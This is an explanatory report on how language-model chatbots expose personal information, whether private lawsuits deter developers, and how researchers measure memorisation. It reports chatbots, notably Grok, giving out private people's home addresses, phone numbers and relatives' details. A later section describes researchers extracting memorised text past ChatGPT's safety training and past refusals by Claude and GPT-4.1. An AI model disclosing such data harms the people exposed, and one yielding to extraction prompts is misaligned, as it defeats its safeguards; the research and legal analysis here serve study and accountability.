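# Private lawsuits as an incentive to prevent memorisation and inference harms in language models

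## How can a language model expose personal information, and who can sue over it?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Developers train these models on vast amounts of text, much of it copied from the public web, and the text includes names, addresses, phone numbers and accounts of people's health, work and families. A chatbot built on such a model can reveal personal information to a stranger, and the person concerned is usually absent from the conversation and may never learn of it. The two main responses in privacy law are for a public authority to investigate and penalise the company, or for the person harmed to sue. Lawyers and legislators have long disagreed about how much private lawsuits add to public enforcement.

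### Addresses and phone numbers

Harrison Dupré's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, published by the technology site Futurism in December 2025, reports a test of xAI's chatbot Grok. The site's journalists gave the free web version the names of 33 people who were not public figures, with prompts as simple as the name and the word "address". Ten prompts returned a correct, current home address, seven an outdated address, and four a correct work address. A dozen returned details of other people, often in a list of people with similar names, and Grok refused one. (These counts total 34, so "a dozen" is probably approximate.) Grok often added phone numbers, emails and the names and addresses of relatives without being asked. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude refused comparable prompts.

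Futurism tested only 33 names and did not explain how it chose them, so the test gives no reliable rate for the whole population. It does show that a stranger could get a private person's address with almost no effort. The OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025), an entry in its monitor of AI failures, classes the disclosures as harm that had already happened, though this classification has no legal force.

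In May 2026, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review on people whom strangers were calling by mistake. One of them, a software developer in Israel, began to get customer service calls after Gemini gave out his number. Guo's article also covered an ongoing study of how people can use chatbots to find personal information. *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), from the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, credits the study to the doctoral student Yael Eiger and two collaborators.

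Guo's report prompted the journalist Matt Novak to ask five chatbots for his phone number. Novak (2026), *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, reports that ChatGPT gave him his phone number and home address from some years earlier, apparently taken from a PDF of a records request he had sent to a US agency in 2016. When he asked for another number, it gave him one belonging to a different Matt Novak in the Los Angeles area. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini withheld his number, and Grok did so even after he pleaded that it was a matter of life and death.

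In November, Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no…*, described how Fernando, a Spanish engineer, received at least eight calls or messages between August and October from people trying to reach an online pharmacy, a bicycle shop, a car wash and other businesses. Where he could trace how they got his number, the source was mostly Gemini, and once ChatGPT. The error also exposed other people's information. One woman sent him a question about a gynaecological treatment, with her name and photograph.

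### Four routes to the same answer

In each of these cases, a user asked a question and a chatbot gave out a stranger's details, but the disclosures probably had different causes.

A model memorises particular training text when it encodes that text in a way that gives it unusually high probability. Extraction is prompting a model to output memorised text. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reports that the AI safety researcher Linda Petrini thought something like this possible in Fernando's case. He has had the number only since 2021 and suspects that a company held it earlier, so old commercial pages listing it could have been in the training data.

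In retrieval, a model looks up live web pages or documents while it answers. The Grok addresses seem to have come from retrieval. Justin Sherman of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, noted in *Dear Chatbots* (2026) that Futurism's screenshots show a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal records, credited as the source of at least some of them. A model can expose information this way without having learned anything about the person, and retraining it would not remove the broker's page.

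Attribute inference means working out a personal fact, such as home city or income, from text that does not state it. Deanonymisation uses similar clues to link a pseudonymous account or text to a named person. Pictures can also provide these clues. When Dave Portnoy, the founder of Barstool Sports, posted a photo of his front lawn, someone asked Grok where it was. Grok gave a specific Florida address and remarked on the manatee mailbox, according to Engadget's *Grok would prefer a second Holocaust over harming Elon Musk*. Grok may have inferred the address from the picture, or it may equally have searched for where Portnoy lives and added the mailbox detail afterwards.

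The last route is an invented detail that happens to match a real person. Language models routinely make up plausible details, and an invented phone number can easily belong to someone. Google suggested this explanation for Fernando's calls. Chance alone is unlikely to have sent customers of both a pharmacy and a bicycle shop to the same man, but José Hernández-Orallo, an AI researcher in Valencia and Cambridge, pointed out that models do not generate digits perfectly at random, so certain combinations can recur.

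Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, draw similar distinctions by describing the model as a data store, a search engine or an inference engine. They also classified 1,322 papers on AI privacy published at leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Leakage of training data accounted for 48.4% of them, inference of personal attributes for 5.8%, and the gathering of scattered public details about a person for 0.2%. A court might therefore find the most expertise on memorisation and very little on the route that Grok most likely took. Their scheme does not include lucky guesses.

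### How personal data gets in, and why the answer hides its origin

Developers build a chatbot in stages. They gather text, filter it, remove some of the duplicates and split the rest into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pre-training, the model is given a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Most passages contribute only slightly to the model's general command of language, but if a passage recurs often enough, the model can become able to reproduce it word for word. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller collection that includes example conversations and people's ratings of answers. Finally, they put the model into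 a product, perhaps with a search tool and an output filter, which blocks or alters answers before the user sees them but doesn't change the model.

Most of the personal data in training sets comes from web scrapes. Mireshghallah and Li cite a scan of the December 2024 archive of Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web that many developers use. The scan found about 12,000 working passwords and access keys, 63% of them on more than one page. Developers filter such archives before training, so fewer would reach a model. But while software can search for passwords and keys by their recognisable formats, a paragraph about a neighbour's divorce has no such format to search for.

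User chats are the other large source. In September 2025 Mireshghallah and Li found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all trained on consumers' conversations by default unless users opted out. Anthropic had only just adopted that policy. At OpenAI, clicking a thumbs-up could still release the whole conversation for training, even if the user had opted out. Chats matter more than their volume suggests because fine-tuning passes repeatedly over a small set of data, which makes memorisation more likely. Mireshghallah and Li think the danger from pre-training text is overstated by comparison. Retrieved pages are not used in training and reach the model only when the user asks.

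An answer does not record which of these paths produced it. The model's parameters contain no index of the documents it was trained on, and a chatbot asked where it found a number only generates more text. A link to a source is good evidence of retrieval, but many answers come without one. In Fernando's case, an ordinary web search for the number found nothing. That is some evidence against retrieval, but it doesn't show whether the number came from an old listing or was invented.

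A model can produce a person's email address without having seen it. If a prompt contains the person's name and their employer's web domain, the model can assemble the address from the usual pattern. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) re-examined apparent leaks in 32 languages using prompts that did not give the answer away. Models reconstructed far less personal data under these conditions, and the study attributes most earlier reports of leakage to cues in the prompts.

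An engineer can get better evidence by repeating the question with the search tool switched off, looking for the number in the training data, or reading the logs of what the system retrieved. The developer holds nearly all of this evidence, and an American claimant can normally get it only through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. How the model obtained the number also determines what the developer could have done differently. Cleaner training data would help against memorisation, but it would not stop the system from retrieving the number from a data broker's live page.

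### Who can act

A private right of action lets the person harmed by a breach of a law sue over it, instead of leaving enforcement only to a public authority. Few American privacy statutes contain one. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic's *Private Rights of Action for Data Privacy* (2024) surveyed the states and found that they generally leave enforcement to the government, with Illinois's biometric law and one part of California's privacy law as notable exceptions. The table compares these two with Texas's biometric law and the main European provision, Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

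| Law | Who may sue | Over what | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | The person affected | Any breach of its rules on fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the face, hand or eye | $1,000 if negligent, $5,000 if intentional or reckless, or the actual loss if greater |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Consumers, for data breaches only; public authorities for the rest | Theft or disclosure of listed data through poor security | $100 to $750 per person per incident ($107 to $799 since an inflation adjustment in 2025), or the actual loss if greater |
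| GDPR, Article 82 | Anyone who suffers damage | Any breach of the regulation | Compensation for proven damage, including distress; no fixed amount |
| Texas Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act | The state attorney general only | Breach of its rules on biometric identifiers | Civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation, which goes to the state |

None of the three American statutes would have helped the people in Futurism's test. The Illinois and Texas laws protect bodily identifiers, not addresses. California's private right covers a short list of data, such as a name together with a social security number, a bank account number with its password, or medical information. It does not cover home addresses or phone numbers. The claimant must also show that the business failed to keep reasonable security, and must give it 30 days to fix the breach before seeking the fixed sum. Fernando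 is in a better position because he is European. He can ask Google and OpenAI to erase the number, and Article 82 lets him claim compensation if he can prove a breach that caused him some damage.

Americans who have no statute to sue under can use the privacy torts, civil wrongs that judges developed case by case. Intrusion upon seclusion covers deliberately prying into someone's private affairs in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Public disclosure of private facts covers widely publicising a private matter in which the public has no legitimate interest. False light covers publicity that creates a highly offensive false impression of someone, though some states do not recognise this tort. Appropriation covers using another person's name or likeness for one's own benefit. Chatbot answers fit these torts poorly because a reply to one user is hardly wide publicity,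 and courts tend not to treat an address in the public record as private.

The next obstacle is that few people can put a figure on what a leaked phone number cost them, and few lawyers will take a case worth a few hundred dollars. Statutory damages address the first problem by fixing a sum per violation that is owed without proof of the size of the loss. Class actions address the second by combining many people's similar claims in one suit. At Illinois's lower rate of $1,000, 10,000 claimants make a $10 million case. In Europe the nearest equivalent is the representative action, which a qualified body such as a consumer association brings for a group. Claimants in US federal courts must also have standing, meaning they must show a concrete injury before the case can proceed, even if a statute promises them a fixed sum.

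In regulator-led enforcement, public authorities can act without an injured claimant. The US Federal Trade Commission can pursue unfair or deceptive business practices, state attorneys general enforce their states' privacy laws, and European data protection authorities can investigate, issue orders and impose fines. Virginia's attorney general, for example, can seek up to $7,500 per violation under a statute that expressly rules out private suits.

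### Deterrence and compensation

In a memo to Vermont, the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic argued for letting people sue because damages compensate the people harmed, whereas fines go to the state. It also argued that companies that see agencies bring few cases would rather risk enforcement than pay for compliance, and that private lawsuits deter them by raising that risk.

A lawsuit can compensate victims without deterring companies, or deter companies without compensating victims. A settlement may pay a million people a small sum each, years later, and leave the company's training data as it was. A credible threat of a lawsuit may also change a company's conduct without anyone receiving money. Deterrence depends on expected liability, which is the sum a developer would owe for a harm multiplied by the chance of being made to pay it. If a leak would cost $10,000 in damages but only one victim in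 a hundred could win, the developer's expected liability is $100 per leak.

The right to sue helps prevent harm only if it changes what developers do beforehand. They could keep more personal data out of training, or train with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the model. They could also filter outputs more strictly, or answer deletion requests with unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data. It is harder to show that private suits caused any of these steps than to show that a developer took them. For example, Grok gave out home addresses in December 2025 but withheld Novak's phone number in May 2026. The difference could be due to bad press, a regulator's inquiry, fear of litigation, ordinary product work, or the fact that one request was for an address and the other for a phone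 number.

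## When does the threat of a lawsuit make a developer more careful?

A developer decides how carefully to train and filter a model before anyone is harmed, so the threat of a lawsuit can affect that decision only as a possible future cost, which the developer weighs against the cost of prevention. Economists have worked out when this comparison leads a company to take the precautions that would be best for society, and much of the theory comes from Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. The theory assumes that companies calculate and care only about money. Some companies care about other things too, but the privacy scholar Solove (2026) argues in *Enforcing Privacy Law*, his testimony to Vermont's legislature, that the best way to judge enforcement is to imagine an amoral company working out whether breaking the law would be profitable.

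### The developer's calculation

Suppose a developer is considering one precaution, such as removing phone numbers from its training data. Its decision depends on six quantities:

- C is the cost of the precaution, including any revenue the developer loses because the product becomes less useful.
- p₀ is the chance of a leak without the precaution, and p₁ is the chance with it.
- H is the total harm a leak would cause, in money.
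- D is the total damages the developer would owe.
- q is the chance that the developer has to pay those damages if a leak happens.

The precaution lowers the chance of a leak by p₀ − p₁, so on average it avoids harm worth H(p₀ − p₁). It is worth taking for society when

H(p₀ − p₁) > C.

The developer, however, does not bear the harm. It bears only the expected liability, so it takes the precaution when

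qD(p₀ − p₁) > C.

The two conditions are the same when qD = H, or D = H/q. If developers pay after only one leak in twenty, damages must be twenty times the harm to give them the right incentive.

Polinsky and Shavell's *Punitive Damages* (1998) uses this reasoning to criticise American courts for emphasising how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was when they award punitive damages, which are sums on top of compensation. For deterrence, they argue, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. They allow a possible exception for malicious acts, where society has no reason to count the injurer's gain as a benefit. On their view, a company whose leaks are easy to notice and trace should pay only for the harm, even if it behaved badly, while one whose leaks usually go unnoticed should pay much more.

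The chance that a developer pays, q, depends on more than the chance of losing at trial. The victim has to learn of the leak, trace it to a particular developer, find a lawyer, establish standing and prove the case. If each of these five steps independently has a 50% chance of success, q is 1/32, or about 0.03.

Uncertainty about the cause can also distort q. A civil court usually requires the claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose 40% of the real people's phone numbers that a chatbot reveals come from memorised text and the rest match by chance. If the court can't distinguish the cases and the developer is liable only for memorised text, the developer wins every time, so lawsuits give it no reason to clean its data. If the share rises to 60%, the developer loses every time and pays even for the 40% that match by chance. Economists have suggested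 proportional liability, under which the developer would pay 40% of the harm in every case in the first situation and 60% in the second, so that its total payments match the harm it caused.

### An illustrative example

In an illustrative example, a leak would expose 10,000 people, who would lose $300 each, so the total harm, H, is $3 million. A precaution costing $400,000 lowers the chance of a leak from 0.5 to 0.1. On average it avoids $3 million × 0.4 = $1.2 million of harm, three times its cost, so the developer should take it.

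If damages equal the harm and the developer pays after one leak in twenty, the precaution saves it 0.05 × $3 million × 0.4 = $60,000 in expected liability. The precaution costs $400,000, so the developer does not take it. With damages equal to the harm, the precaution would save more than it costs only if q, the share of leaks after which the developer pays, were above one third.

Statutory damages can make up some of the difference. At $1,000 per person, D is $10 million, and the developer breaks even when q is 0.1. The table shows how the result changes with the damages and the chance of paying them.

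| Damages per person | Chance of paying (q) | Liability the precaution avoids | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 0.05 | $60,000 | Nothing |
| $1,000 | 0.05 | $200,000 | Nothing |
| $1,000 | 0.1 | $400,000 | Breaks even |
| $1,000 | 0.3 | $1.2 million | Takes the precaution; its incentive equals the harm avoided |
| $1,000 | 0.9 | $3.6 million | Takes it, and would also take precautions that cost more than the harm they avoid |
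| $6,000 | 0.05 | $1.2 million | Takes the precaution; its incentive equals the harm avoided |

A fixed sum therefore gives the right incentive at only one value of q. A legislature that chooses $1,000 is in effect guessing how often claimants will succeed before anyone has brought a case.

Punitive damages could in principle be adjusted case by case, but they have limits too. Calandrillo (2010), in *Penalizing Punitive Damages*, shares Polinsky and Shavell's view of when to award them and criticises the US Supreme Court for treating ten times compensatory damages as a ceiling. In the example, that ceiling would allow $30 million in punitive damages on top of $3 million in compensation. With q at 0.05, the precaution would then save the developer $660,000, enough to justify spending $400,000 on it but not $1 million. Society would still gain from a $1 million precaution that avoided $1.2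 million of harm.

### Too much deterrence

At $1,000 per person and a q of 0.9, the developer would pay up to $3.6 million for a precaution that avoids $1.2 million of harm. It might, for example, block every question about a named person and lose $3 million in sales. Users could then no longer ask about a senator's voting record or find a plumber's business number. Calandrillo writes that excessive damages generally push prices above the optimum and sales below it. A developer might also withdraw a useful product.

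Damages that exceed the harm are most likely to cause excessive precaution where a company owes them for every leak, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so higher damages give it no reason to do more. A clear statutory rule has the same effect, because a company can comply and stop there. But when companies cannot predict what a court will count as reasonable, they have a reason to do more than necessary in case the court makes a mistake, and high damages strengthen that reason. Large fixed sums are therefore riskier when they accompany a vague duty, such as a duty to take "appropriate" steps against memorisation, than when they accompany a specific one.

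Schwartzstein and Shleifer consider activities whose benefits to society exceed the company's profits, as can happen with new technology. Fear of litigation may stop a company from carrying out such an activity even when it would be worthwhile overall. To reduce this risk, they suggest that regulators assess the activity's dangers in advance and set safety standards. Compliance should sometimes reduce the damages a company owes and sometimes protect it from suit entirely. This only helps if the regulator sets the standards well, because a weak standard combined with full protection from suit would remove the incentive to do more than the standard requires.

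### Paying less without leaking less

The developer's expected liability before any leak is the chance of a leak times qD. It can reduce this by making leaks less likely or by lowering q. To lower q, it might write consent to broad uses of data into its terms of service. It might also require users to give up class actions and accept arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court. Or it might keep no records of what it trained on or what its system retrieved, so that claimants find little in discovery.

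Suppose statutory damages are $1,000 per person and q is 0.3, which together give exactly the right incentive in the example. The developer then finds that it can add terms that cut q to 0.05 for $20,000 in legal fees. The table compares its options, again with illustrative figures.

| What the developer does | Cost now | Expected liability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
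| Takes the precaution | $400,000 | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| Changes its terms | $20,000 | $250,000 | $270,000 |
| Both | $420,000 | $50,000 | $470,000 |

Changing the terms is the developer's cheapest option, and once it has done so, the precaution costs more than it saves, so the chance of a leak stays at one half. Raising damages may not fix this, because higher damages also give the developer more reason to change the terms.

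How well the threat of a lawsuit works depends on who the victim is. An arbitration clause normally binds people who accepted it, so it may stop a user whose own conversations leaked from joining a class action. Chatbots gave strangers the phone number of Fernando, the Spanish engineer. That could have happened even if he had never used a chatbot, in which case a clause in the terms of service would not normally bind him. Missing records hurt both users and non-users.

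### Lawsuits or regulation

A public authority can also set rules and check whether companies follow them before anyone is harmed. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) gave four factors for choosing between regulation and liability: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and how much each system costs to run. He concluded that liability suits the typical civil wrong, and that serious hazards to health and the environment need direct regulation.

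A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), gives the mathematics for companies that differ in how much harm they could do. Each company knows its own risk, but the regulator knows only how risks vary across companies, so it has to set one standard for all of them. The best standard is the level of care that would suit a company of average risk, which means safer companies take too much care and more dangerous ones too little. Under liability, each company adjusts its care to its own risk, but it takes too little care if it may escape a lawsuit or can't pay full damages.

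The strongest reason to rely on liability for privacy harms from language models is that developers know more than outsiders about the risks. A developer knows what it scraped, how it filtered the data and whether its chatbot can search the web, and it can run tests that outsiders can't. A uniform rule about training data would miss leaks through retrieval, and it might burden a developer whose model rarely repeats its training data. But a developer may not know what its model has memorised, and it has little idea which of the people it exposes are hiding from a violent former partner. Shavell extended his model to cases where the regulator knows something about the risk that companies don't, and he showed that regulation could then correct companies that underestimate the danger. An authority that receives complaints about many chatbots might have that kind of knowledge.

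A company's ability to pay matters because it can't lose more than it has. A company with $5 million in assets has the same incentive to prevent $50 million in harm as to prevent $5 million. The largest AI companies could pay for most leaks. A start-up that adapts a downloadable model might not be able to, and it could expose just as many people. Statutory damages can also grow beyond what even a large company can pay. *Privacy Harms* (Citron and Solove, 2022) cites a 2021 T-Mobile data breach that affected more than 40 million people, and at $1,000 each, a class that size could claim over $40 billion. A company that expects bankruptcy either way has no added incentive to keep a leak to 40 million people instead of 80 million.

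The strongest reason for regulation is that those who cause harm may escape being sued. Shavell argued that this might happen because the harm is hard to trace to its source or is spread across many people. He had mainly health and environmental risks in mind, but both often apply to leaks from chatbots, which the victims may never learn about. A regulator can test chatbots without waiting for a victim to come forward.

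Shavell (2012) argued that a negligence rule has an inherent administrative cost advantage over regulation, because a court examines a company's precautions only if harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to inspect companies that never harm anyone. This saves a lot of money when there are millions of people to inspect, such as drivers, but less when a small number of companies train the most widely used models. A privacy suit that depends on expert evidence about training data could also be expensive.

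Victims and their lawyers also decide whether to sue based on what they can recover, without considering the effect on future developers, so they can bring too few suits or too many from society's point of view. Someone who lost $300 will not spend $5,000 on a lawsuit, even if the prospect of such suits would have persuaded the developer to prevent $1.2 million of harm. Class actions and fixed damages make suing worthwhile, but they can do so even when the suit deters nothing, for instance because no affordable precaution would have helped.

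Shavell's model generally favours combining liability with regulation. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would alone, because liability leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it. But if the probability of a suit (q) or companies' assets are low enough, liability leads no company to exceed the standard, and the regulator should set it as if lawsuits did not exist. If every injurer were certain to be sued and able to pay in full, liability alone would be enough. Much of the disagreement about private privacy suits is therefore about how low q is and how far the law can raise it.

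### The argument among privacy scholars

Citron and Solove think American courts have kept q and D lower than legislators intended. Privacy violations often cause each person a small harm, such as anxiety or unwanted messages, but the total across millions of people is large. Public enforcers can bring only a handful of cases a year. Legislators responded with private rights of action and statutory damages, which work like a bounty for enforcing the law, but courts still required proof of harm. In *Doe v. Chao* (2004), the Supreme Court held that claimants under the federal Privacy Act had to prove actual damages to receive the minimum award. In *Federal Aviation Administration v. Cooper* (2012), it held that emotional distress did not count as actual damages under that act. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), it applied the standing requirement to suits under such statutes.

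Citron and Solove want courts to match the remedy to the purpose of the suit and not to require proof of harm when it is irrelevant to that purpose. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal academics discuss new scholarship, Congress sometimes sets up a compensation scheme when its real aim is to deter widespread harm. If the aim is deterrence, it matters more that the developer pays than whether each recipient can prove a $300 loss.

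Solove argues for private suits largely because public enforcement is weak. The Federal Trade Commission brought 101 internet privacy actions from 2009 to 2019 and had 61 staff working on privacy in 2020. Investigations can take from two to more than five years, and by then an AI company may have released several new generations of models. Private suits need no public enforcement budget, and they continue when a new administration loses interest. Most state courts do not apply the federal standing rules, so claimants may be able to sue there under state law. But lawsuits can also be slow, and a judgment may come after the model at issue has been replaced.

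In *Private Rights of Action in Privacy Law* (2022), Scholz sorted American privacy laws by who can enforce them. She considers the laws on medical and children's data, which only the government can enforce, inadequate. Websites have avoided the children's law by having users state that they are over 13. She also cites a study finding that medical privacy officials concentrate on cases involving groups of patients and usually do nothing for a single victim. But she doesn't think private suits are enough on their own either. The privacy torts rely entirely on private claimants, and most commentators consider them ineffective. Trade secret law is also privately enforced but works well. Scholz attributes much of the difference to proof of harm, since courts readily accept that a company is harmed when a rival takes its secrets. She concludes that laws work best when both the government and individuals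 can enforce them, partly because discovery in private cases can uncover facts that regulators then use.

Her comparison is suggestive, but these laws differ in many ways besides who enforces them. Companies that sue over trade secrets can afford good lawyers, and they usually know what was taken. People whose details a chatbot gives out often lack both advantages.

The Institute for Legal Reform, part of the US Chamber of Commerce, argues that private privacy suits undermine regulators, clutter the courts and chill innovation, and that agency enforcement often produces much better results. American Action Forum's *A Primer on Data Privacy Enforcement Options* warns that too broad a definition of harm could deter innovation by leaving companies unsure of their liability. The Chamber represents companies that would be defendants, but the concern about uncertainty is consistent with the economic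 theory. Solove replies that claims of runaway litigation are overblown, that judges can reduce excessive awards, and that so many violations now go unpunished that more suits are unlikely to lead to over-enforcement.

Some privacy scholars, as well as businesses, have complained that lawyers profit most from class actions. Citron and Solove wrote in an earlier abstract of their article, posted on the blog of Solove's training company TeachPrivacy, that class actions "often enrich lawyers but fail to achieve meaningful deterrence," though the published abstract omits this. High legal fees do not in themselves weaken deterrence, because the developer loses the same amount whoever receives it. They matter if lawyers settle for too little to collect a fee quickly, which reduces D, or choose cases that are easy to win over those where the harm is greatest. Scholz also worries that claimants and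 their lawyers may put their own interests above deterring future misconduct.

Lawsuits can also encourage paper compliance. A court can easily see a privacy policy, a consent box or an auditor's certificate, but it is much harder for a court to see whether a model has memorised someone's address. If documents reduce a developer's chance of losing a lawsuit as much as better filtering does, and cost less, the developer will choose the documents. Regulators who inspect documents instead of models create the same incentive.

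A failed Florida privacy bill is indirect evidence that companies take the threat of private suits seriously. In 2021 the state's House passed the bill, which included a private right of action, by 118 votes to 1. According to Scholz, industry pressure led the Senate to pass a version without the right to sue, which the House refused to accept. Companies evidently expected private suits to cost them more than enforcement by the attorney general. But they would oppose costly suits even if the suits didn't make them more careful.

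Solove testified that private litigation has significant deterrent effects, but he gave no figures. He also cited studies showing poor compliance with privacy laws, which are evidence that current enforcement is weak but don't show that private suits would work better. A good test would compare similar companies, some exposed to private suits and some not, and measure their precautions before and after the law changed. The closest comparison is between Illinois and Texas, which enforce biometric privacy in different ways.

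## How much personal data do models memorise, and can a victim prove it?

To prove that a model memorised their details, a victim has to rule out that it guessed them or found them through a live web search. Computer scientists have worked on much the same problem for years, but mostly with books and encyclopedia articles, which are easier to test than phone numbers.

### How researchers measure extraction

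The usual test for memorisation needs a passage that the researcher knows was in the training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the standard method in both research and developers' release reports. The researcher takes 100 tokens of the passage, roughly 75 words, and splits them into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. The model receives only the prefix and generates 50 more tokens, choosing the most probable one at each step. If the result matches the suffix exactly, the passage counts as extracted. Repeating the test on thousands of passages gives an extraction rate for the model.

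The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long match is less likely to occur by chance than a short one. Suppose a passage is predictable enough that a model which has never seen it gives each correct token a probability of one half. The model would produce 10 correct tokens in a row about once in 1,000 attempts, but 50 in a row only about once in a quadrillion. A 50-token match is therefore strong evidence of memorisation, and a 10-token match is much weaker evidence.

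In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, checked 1,800 suspicious samples against its training data, and found 604 memorised passages, some with real people's names and contact details. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted memorised text from ChatGPT despite its safety training, including one string of more than 4,000 characters. They didn't have OpenAI's training data, so they counted only outputs that matched at least 50 tokens in a large collection of text that OpenAI had probably used. Researchers have since moved from counting exact matches to calculating probabilities, and from short passages to whole books.

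The usual test for memorisation misses a lot because it takes the most probable token at each step and counts only exact matches with the training text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. When Meta's Llama 1 13B samples its answers at random according to their probabilities, it completes one passage word for word about one time in seven. The usual test records no extraction, because the most probable tokens lead to slightly different wording. Three nearly identical versions of the ending together have a probability of about 36%. Allowing for such small differences raised the share of Wikipedia passages extractable from OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, from 1.42% to 2.57%. A chatbot that gave out someone's address one time in seven could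 pass the usual test and still reveal it to many people.

### Why a match is not proof

A model can also reproduce text that it never saw in training, as Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) show in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*. Earlier research had searched for a short prompt that would make a model produce a known sentence, and treated success as a sign of memorisation. The method worked for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Using Llama 2 13B, Cooper and colleagues found that it also worked for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training data ended. Llama may well have memorised Gretzky's line, but the method's success doesn't show that it did.

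Their remedy is a matched comparison. The researcher runs the same procedure on control passages that the model can't have seen, and that resemble the tested passage in source, format and length. Each passage gets a score based on how probable the model makes it. The researcher then calculates

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the tested passage) / (number of controls + 1).

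Suppose a conformal test compares a passage with 99 controls. If no control scores as high as the passage, p is 1/100, or 0.01. If four do, p is 5/100, or 0.05. A passage the model had never seen would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it would rank first only 1% of the time. A researcher who decided in advance to accept a 1% risk of a false claim would therefore report memorisation only in the first case.

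A model may have memorised a passage that fails the test, because a different prompt might have brought it out. A developer therefore can't use a failed test to show that its model hasn't memorised the passage. The 1% risk of a false positive applies to each passage separately, so if lawyers tested the details of 10,000 class members whose data were never used in training, the details of about 100 would appear to have been memorised.

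Cooper and colleagues tested how often OLMo 2 32B reproduced 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2021 to 2023, which were in its training data, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, which were too recent to be included. With a 10-token suffix, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the 2024 passages. The second figure is the test's false-positive rate, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction would be expected even on text the model had never seen. With a 50-token suffix, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single 2024 passage that overlapped with the training data.

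Researchers treat a false claim of memorisation as worse than a missed one, so they want a very low false-positive rate. The civil standard, "more likely than not", is less demanding, and a 10-token match might sometimes meet it. In the OLMo experiment, training text produced matches 4.1 times as often as new text. If a court initially put the chance that a passage was in the training data at 50%, a match would raise it to about 80%. Starting from 10%, it would rise only to 31%, and the claimant would lose. The rates for phone numbers would be different, but the calculation shows how much a claimant gains from knowing what was in the training data.

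### Memorised but practically impossible to extract

To test single documents, Cooper and colleagues compared four books that Llama 3.1 70B had trained on with newer books by the same authors. They counted a 50-token passage from a training book as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any such passage in the paired newer book, ignoring the newer book's quotations from older works. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

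The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹ because the model is very unlikely to generate any particular passage it hasn't seen. A passage can therefore clear the threshold by a wide margin and still be practically impossible to extract. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For the *Gatsby* passage, ten attempts would give a 79% chance. For a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance would require about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand a second. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Cooper and colleagues propose calling text extractable only if it passes the matched comparison and would almost certainly appear within a realistic number of attempts.

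If a model has a 10⁻²¹ probability of generating a person's address, it has almost certainly not revealed the address to anyone. That person would have no claim under a law that applies only when data is disclosed, but might have one under a law that restricts what companies store, if that law treats the model as a store of personal data.

### Books from commercial systems

In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether four commercial systems would release memorised books despite their safeguards. They used 13 books, most of which Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised heavily. They had each system continue a book from a short opening, and counted only near-exact copies of passages at least 100 words long. They had to overcome refusals by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter book.

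| System | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact run | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four systems' training cutoffs, and none could continue even its opening.

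The researchers generally ran each test once and tuned the settings for each system, so the results don't show which system memorises most. GPT-4.1's figure is low because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, and the researchers recovered more when they restarted at each chapter. All four systems are now old, and the tests don't directly show how much their successors memorise.

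Ahmed and colleagues had no access to the companies' training data, but they could still claim memorisation because a model would not reproduce thousands of words of a novel by chance. An author can therefore prove memorisation from outside the company, sometimes for a few dollars.

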